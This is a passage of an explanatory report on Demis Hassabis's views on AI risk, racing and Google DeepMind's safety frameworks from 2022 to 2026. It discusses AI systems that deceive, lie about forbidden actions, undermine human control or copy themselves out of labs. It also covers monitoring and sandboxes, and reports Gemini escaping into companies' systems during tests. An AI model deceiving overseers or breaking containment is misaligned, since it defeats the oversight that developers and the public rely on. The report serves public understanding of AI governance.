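Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was much more pessimistic at about the same time. Burleigh reported his forecast that AI could automate half of entry-level roles within five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Both forecasts could come true, because Amodei was describing losses up to about 2030 and Hassabis a long-run pattern in which new work replaces old. The new jobs could still come too late to help young office workers who lose theirs in the next few years.

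The historical pattern of new jobs replacing old ones is also weaker evidence for AGI than for earlier inventions. Power looms couldn't do the new jobs that industrialisation created, but AGI, by Hassabis's definition, could do every cognitive job, old or new. People would be left mainly with work that others want a human to do. He also expects the change to be ten times as large as the Industrial Revolution and ten times as fast, taking a decade instead of a century. Workers would therefore have much less time to retrain. At Stanford he was more cautious than he had been with Levy. He thought AI could make people "super powered" for at least the next ten years, but said it was hard to predict anything beyond that.

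## How did Hassabis reconcile fast releases with safety?

Hassabis was calling for caution before ChatGPT made speed a priority at Google. "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," he said in TIME's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* (2023). "Move fast and break things" was once Facebook's motto, which encouraged engineers to release technology first and fix problems later. Hassabis compared some AI developers to experimenters who don't realize they are handling dangerous material. The profile came out in January 2023, but Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, dated the interview to November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release, so Hassabis wasn't simply reacting to being overtaken by a rival.

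DeepMind had its own chatbot, Sparrow, at the time. According to TIME, the company was holding it back to work on features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources, and was considering a limited release in 2023. In Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (March 2023), Hassabis said developers should analyze the benefits and risks "every time" before a release.

On May 30, 2023, Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. It began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," and ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as signatories. The statement includes no specific requests of laboratories, so both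 people who wanted a halt and people building AGI could sign it. Hassabis's signature shows that he took the risk of extinction seriously, but not what he thought Google should do about it.

### What he told Wired about the dangers

Hassabis gave part of the answer four weeks later in his first Wired interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis Says Its Next Algorithm Will Eclipse ChatGPT*. According to the article, he thought AI's potential benefits, such as discoveries in health and climate science, made it "imperative" that humanity not stop developing it. This is the reporter's paraphrase, so "imperative" may not be Hassabis's own word. That October he told The Guardian, in *The great debate* (2023), that he was "not in the pessimistic camp".

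Hassabis reportedly told Levy in Wired's June 2025 interview that the main dangers were bad actors and the technical risk of the AI systems themselves, and also discussed regulation. He had explained the same two dangers, and his reasoning, to Perrigo in an interview whose transcript TIME published about five weeks earlier.

Bad actors, from individuals to rogue states, could use a beneficial system for harm, such as using one that finds cures to find toxins. Developers have to give scientists access while denying it to people who would misuse it, which Hassabis called "a really hard conundrum to solve". The technical risk grows as systems become more autonomous. Developers have to understand and control them, and build guardrails that a very capable, self-improving system can't move.

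Preventing people from misusing AI and keeping control of the AI itself are separate problems, and solving one won't necessarily help with the other. A company could restrict access to a few trusted scientists and still fail to control the system they were using. And a system that reliably obeyed its user would also obey a terrorist who gained access to it.

Perrigo asked whether AI systems would seek power and escape human control by default, or whether that was only a remote possibility. Hassabis said nobody knew, and took the disagreement among leading researchers as evidence that the field couldn't yet measure the risk. He thought control might prove easier than expected, but he still considered the risk significant and wanted researchers to quantify it in advance.

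### The case for staying in the race

Hassabis didn't present his case for continuing as a formal argument, but his remarks between 2022 and 2025 fit together as one:

1. AI could bring enormous benefits, which people would lose if development stopped.
2. One laboratory can't stop development by withdrawing, because its competitors would carry on.
3. Researchers need to work with the most advanced systems to learn how to make them safe.
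4. A careful laboratory should therefore keep building at the frontier, test its systems before release, and press for rules that bind everyone.

Hassabis told Perrigo that he would be very worried about society if he didn't know AI was coming, and he compared AI to the cavalry. He doubted that countries would act together quickly enough on climate change, so he expected technology to provide the solution.

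AlphaFold, Hassabis's best example of a benefit, is a specialized system and wasn't part of a race to release general-purpose models. He told Patel in February 2024 that DeepMind had never thought it needed to wait for AGI to help the world, and that it would have produced more specialized systems like AlphaFold if the public hadn't taken to chatbots. AlphaFold is therefore a better argument against stopping all AI research than for releasing general models quickly. To justify quick releases, Hassabis has to rely on benefits that only AGI could bring, which are larger but much less certain.

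Hassabis told Axios in February 2025 that developers would build powerful agents because such systems would be more useful, economically and scientifically. He added that they would also be more dangerous in the wrong hands.

On the third premise, Patel asked what Hassabis would need to know about a model before letting it accelerate its own development. He replied that he would need to understand such systems much better before he could even write a checklist. Studying frontier models is one way to gain that understanding, but a laboratory can study a model without selling it to the public, so this premise supports building advanced systems more than releasing them.

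Hassabis also told Patel that releasing products helps correct research. Researchers who stay in a "research bunker" may improve their own measurements without improving anything that people care about, and real use reveals this. Yet in the same interview he warned against "live A/B testing" of very consequential systems. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. The two remarks are compatible if the company's own tests are good enough to find the serious dangers before release, leaving only minor faults for users to discover.

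### The objection that taking part speeds up the race

A lab that joins the race to make it safer also adds to the competition. Its releases put pressure on other labs to release sooner, and its discoveries can make their models stronger. It may then have less time for safety research than if it had stayed out.

DeepMind faced a version of this problem in early 2022 with a paper on its Chinchilla model. The paper showed that the industry had been training many of its leading models inefficiently and could get more capability from the same computing power. DeepMind's internal ethics board discussed whether publishing would help less scrupulous firms build powerful systems without proper safeguards. The company published anyway, partly because "we weren't the only people to know", Hassabis told TIME.

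Hassabis gives a similar reply to the broader objection, that holding back alone wouldn't prevent the outcome. This reply is weaker than it sounds for Chinchilla, because even if several laboratories already knew the result, publication gave it to all the others and saved them the cost of finding it. Hassabis seems to have seen this problem, because he also told TIME that AI companies might soon have to stop publishing so openly. He was worried about "freeloaders", including nation states, who read the research without contributing to it.

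Each leading laboratory may be right that the others would continue without it, but together they create the race that each says it can't stop. Hassabis admitted in his interview with Axios that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe.

Hassabis's case for continuing to build AI depended on international rules, since he thought a single country's rules would leave nations competing with one another. He gave the interview at an AI summit in Paris where the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement on AI safety, which critics had already faulted for containing no enforceable commitments. He compared the problem to climate change and said that declining cooperation "doesn't bode well", but he had no specific plan for reversing it.

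### Tests, pauses and who should decide

A year earlier, Hassabis had told Patel that the field lacked good tests for whether a system could deceive people or copy its own code out of a laboratory. He considered deception especially important because a system that honestly reported its reasoning could help people check the rest of its behavior. He compared this to playing chess with Garry Kasparov, whose best moves he couldn't have found himself but could have understood once Kasparov explained them. One weakness of the comparison is that an explanation is useful only if the system is telling the truth, which a test for deception would have to establish first.

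He also suggested that developers could use specialized AI tools to summarize what a more general system was doing, or could examine its internal representations, much as neuroscientists study activity in a brain. They could run experiments in "hardened sandboxes", secure simulated environments that contain the AI and keep hackers out.

Patel asked what would make him stop training Gemini 2. Hassabis described a system that did something its developers had explicitly told it not to do, and then lied about it. He said a laboratory should "ideally pause" and find out why before continuing. If tests showed that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, Google would need to fix the problem before general release, for instance by removing some training data or adding guardrails. He gave no threshold for either decision. His "ideally" also left open whether Google would pause if a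 competitor was about to overtake it.

Hassabis said AI was "much bigger than any one company" and that governments, universities and civil society should help decide how to use it, preferably with discussion at the level of the United Nations. Google DeepMind already had internal safety councils, and he promised Patel that it would publish more about its rules during 2024.

### What Google did

In December 2023, Google held back Gemini Ultra for safety testing, which was consistent with Hassabis's advice but also had commercial benefits. He told Platformer that the company was also looking for other ways to fine-tune the model. Google could advertise Ultra's benchmark results in the meantime. In the same interview, Pichai said there would be moments when the whole field could "take a breather" and catch up on safeguards, and Hassabis agreed.

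In May 2024, Google DeepMind kept Hassabis's promise to Patel by publishing its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework sets "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Researchers test models for early signs that they are approaching a level. If a model reaches one, the company can tighten security to stop thieves from copying the model, and restrict what users can do with it.

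In February 2025 Google revised the framework to recommend security measures for the different levels and added a plan for systems that might deliberately undermine human control. In September 2025 it added a level for harmful manipulation, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. It also extended its safety reviews to some large internal deployments.

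The framework makes Hassabis's general advice more concrete, but Google writes the rules, runs most of the tests and interprets the results. In the February 2025 version, Google also said that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This is reasonable if one company's restraint achieves little, but it means Google's protections could weaken when competition is strongest, which is when Hassabis thinks the technology is hardest to keep safe.

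In April 2025 Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which concentrates on misuse and misalignment, closely matching the dangers Hassabis described to Perrigo that month. The paper recommends preventing misuse by keeping dangerous capabilities away from bad actors through security, monitoring and limits on access. Misalignment means that a system knowingly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The paper proposes training models to avoid it, and monitoring and restricting them in case the training fails. This is evidence of serious safety research at the company, but a research agenda doesn't commit Google to delaying a product until the research succeeds.

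Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a safety report. It published a model card, a short document describing the model and its tests, on April 16. Critics said the card was late and contained too little to judge the model's risks. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a promise to be open about safety, which it had made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024.

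Google answered that the March version was experimental, that it had tested the model before releasing it, and that it would publish fuller documentation when the model became generally available. It published a longer technical report in June. The public could use the "experimental" model for three weeks before outsiders could read even a summary of the results, though this delay doesn't prove that Google skipped its tests. With Ultra, Google had published a technical report before releasing the model.

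Competition between countries affected another safeguard. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis obtained Google's pledge not to use the laboratory's technology for military purposes. By April 2025 the pledge was gone, and Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the American and Israeli militaries, according to Perrigo. Hassabis denied that he had compromised. He said that the world had become more dangerous, that democratic values might not prevail, and that freely downloadable models had made much of the technology available to everyone anyway. The last reason resembles his defense of Chinchilla, in which he also argued that Google's restraint would have made little difference. He maintained that the benefits of any project still had to "substantially outweigh" the risk of harm.

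Google confirmed in 2026 that Gemini had entered real companies' systems during tests, The Indian Express reported that September. This was a failure of the kind of containment Hassabis had recommended to Patel.

### The race in 2026

At an event in London in April 2026, Hassabis spoke of a "gnawing feeling" that "getting AGI safely over the line for humanity" mattered much more than the commercial race (Ahmed, 2026, *Forget the chatbot wars*). He expected this to be "very hard" in the current geopolitical environment.

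In July, Hassabis put forward the specific plan he had lacked in Paris. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he called for "urgent action" on the risks that might arise as AGI approached, including cyberattacks and nuclear and biological threats. He proposed an American-led standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices securities brokers in the United States. The industry funds FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it.

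Under the plan, laboratories would give the new body their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. This would be voluntary at first, but The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says nobody in the world knows what happens next* reported that it would later become mandatory. If the body found major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Hassabis wanted the body to start work within months, ideally before the end of the year. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said that leaders of the other major laboratories agreed at a high level and that his talks with the American government had been "very positive".

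A waiting period for all laboratories would deal with part of the collective problem, because no laboratory would lose ground to rivals by waiting. It would also have given outside evaluators up to a month to examine Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. In practice, the public got the model three weeks before the model card.

The voluntary stage is the weakest part of the plan, since the least cautious laboratory would have the most to gain by staying out. Industry funding could also make the body reluctant to delay its largest contributors. And an American organization has no authority over Chinese developers, although Hassabis had said the year before that the rules had to be international. Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* on July 21 that support for the idea was growing, in the same newsletter that covered the surprise release of Kimi K3 by the Chinese laboratory Moonshot.

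Hassabis endorsed a slower pace more directly in September, after he had handed over the daily running of Google DeepMind. Early that month Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). A few days later, on September 12, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. Altman and xAI's owner, Elon Musk, agreed with him. Hassabis wrote on X that the details needed refining but that the "direction is correct" (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). Berkowitz wrote that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

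Amodei was proposing slower releases of frontier models, not a complete halt to research. Shane Legg, Hassabis's co-founder, told the Financial Times that the idea was worth considering and that capabilities must not get ahead of safety, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). Legg was speaking as Google DeepMind opened the DeepMind Institute to study AGI's effects on society. He leads the institute with Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika.

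One of the institute's first essays, by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, criticized OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for what they saw as a worrying decline in the transparency of its reasoning. When a model reasons in readable language, people have some chance of noticing deception, the trait that had worried Hassabis in 2024. Shah and Dragan warned that competition could weaken companies' incentive to preserve this transparency, and thought regulation could help. They also believed companies could keep building more capable models as long as they designed them to be transparent. Google DeepMind can make this argument more easily about a competitor's product than about Gemini, but the same standard would apply to both.

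Public support for slowing down hadn't stopped frontier releases. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, less than three weeks after Hassabis backed Amodei. The timing doesn't show that Hassabis was insincere, since the laboratories had agreed on a direction without settling the details, and Kavukcuoglu now oversaw Gemini's development.

In October Hassabis called for a balance between regulating AI and seizing its opportunities, according to The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026). On December 1 he backed the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who wanted countries to manage AI's risks together. IT之家's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026) reported that Hassabis called regulation and governance "very important" in a post on X.
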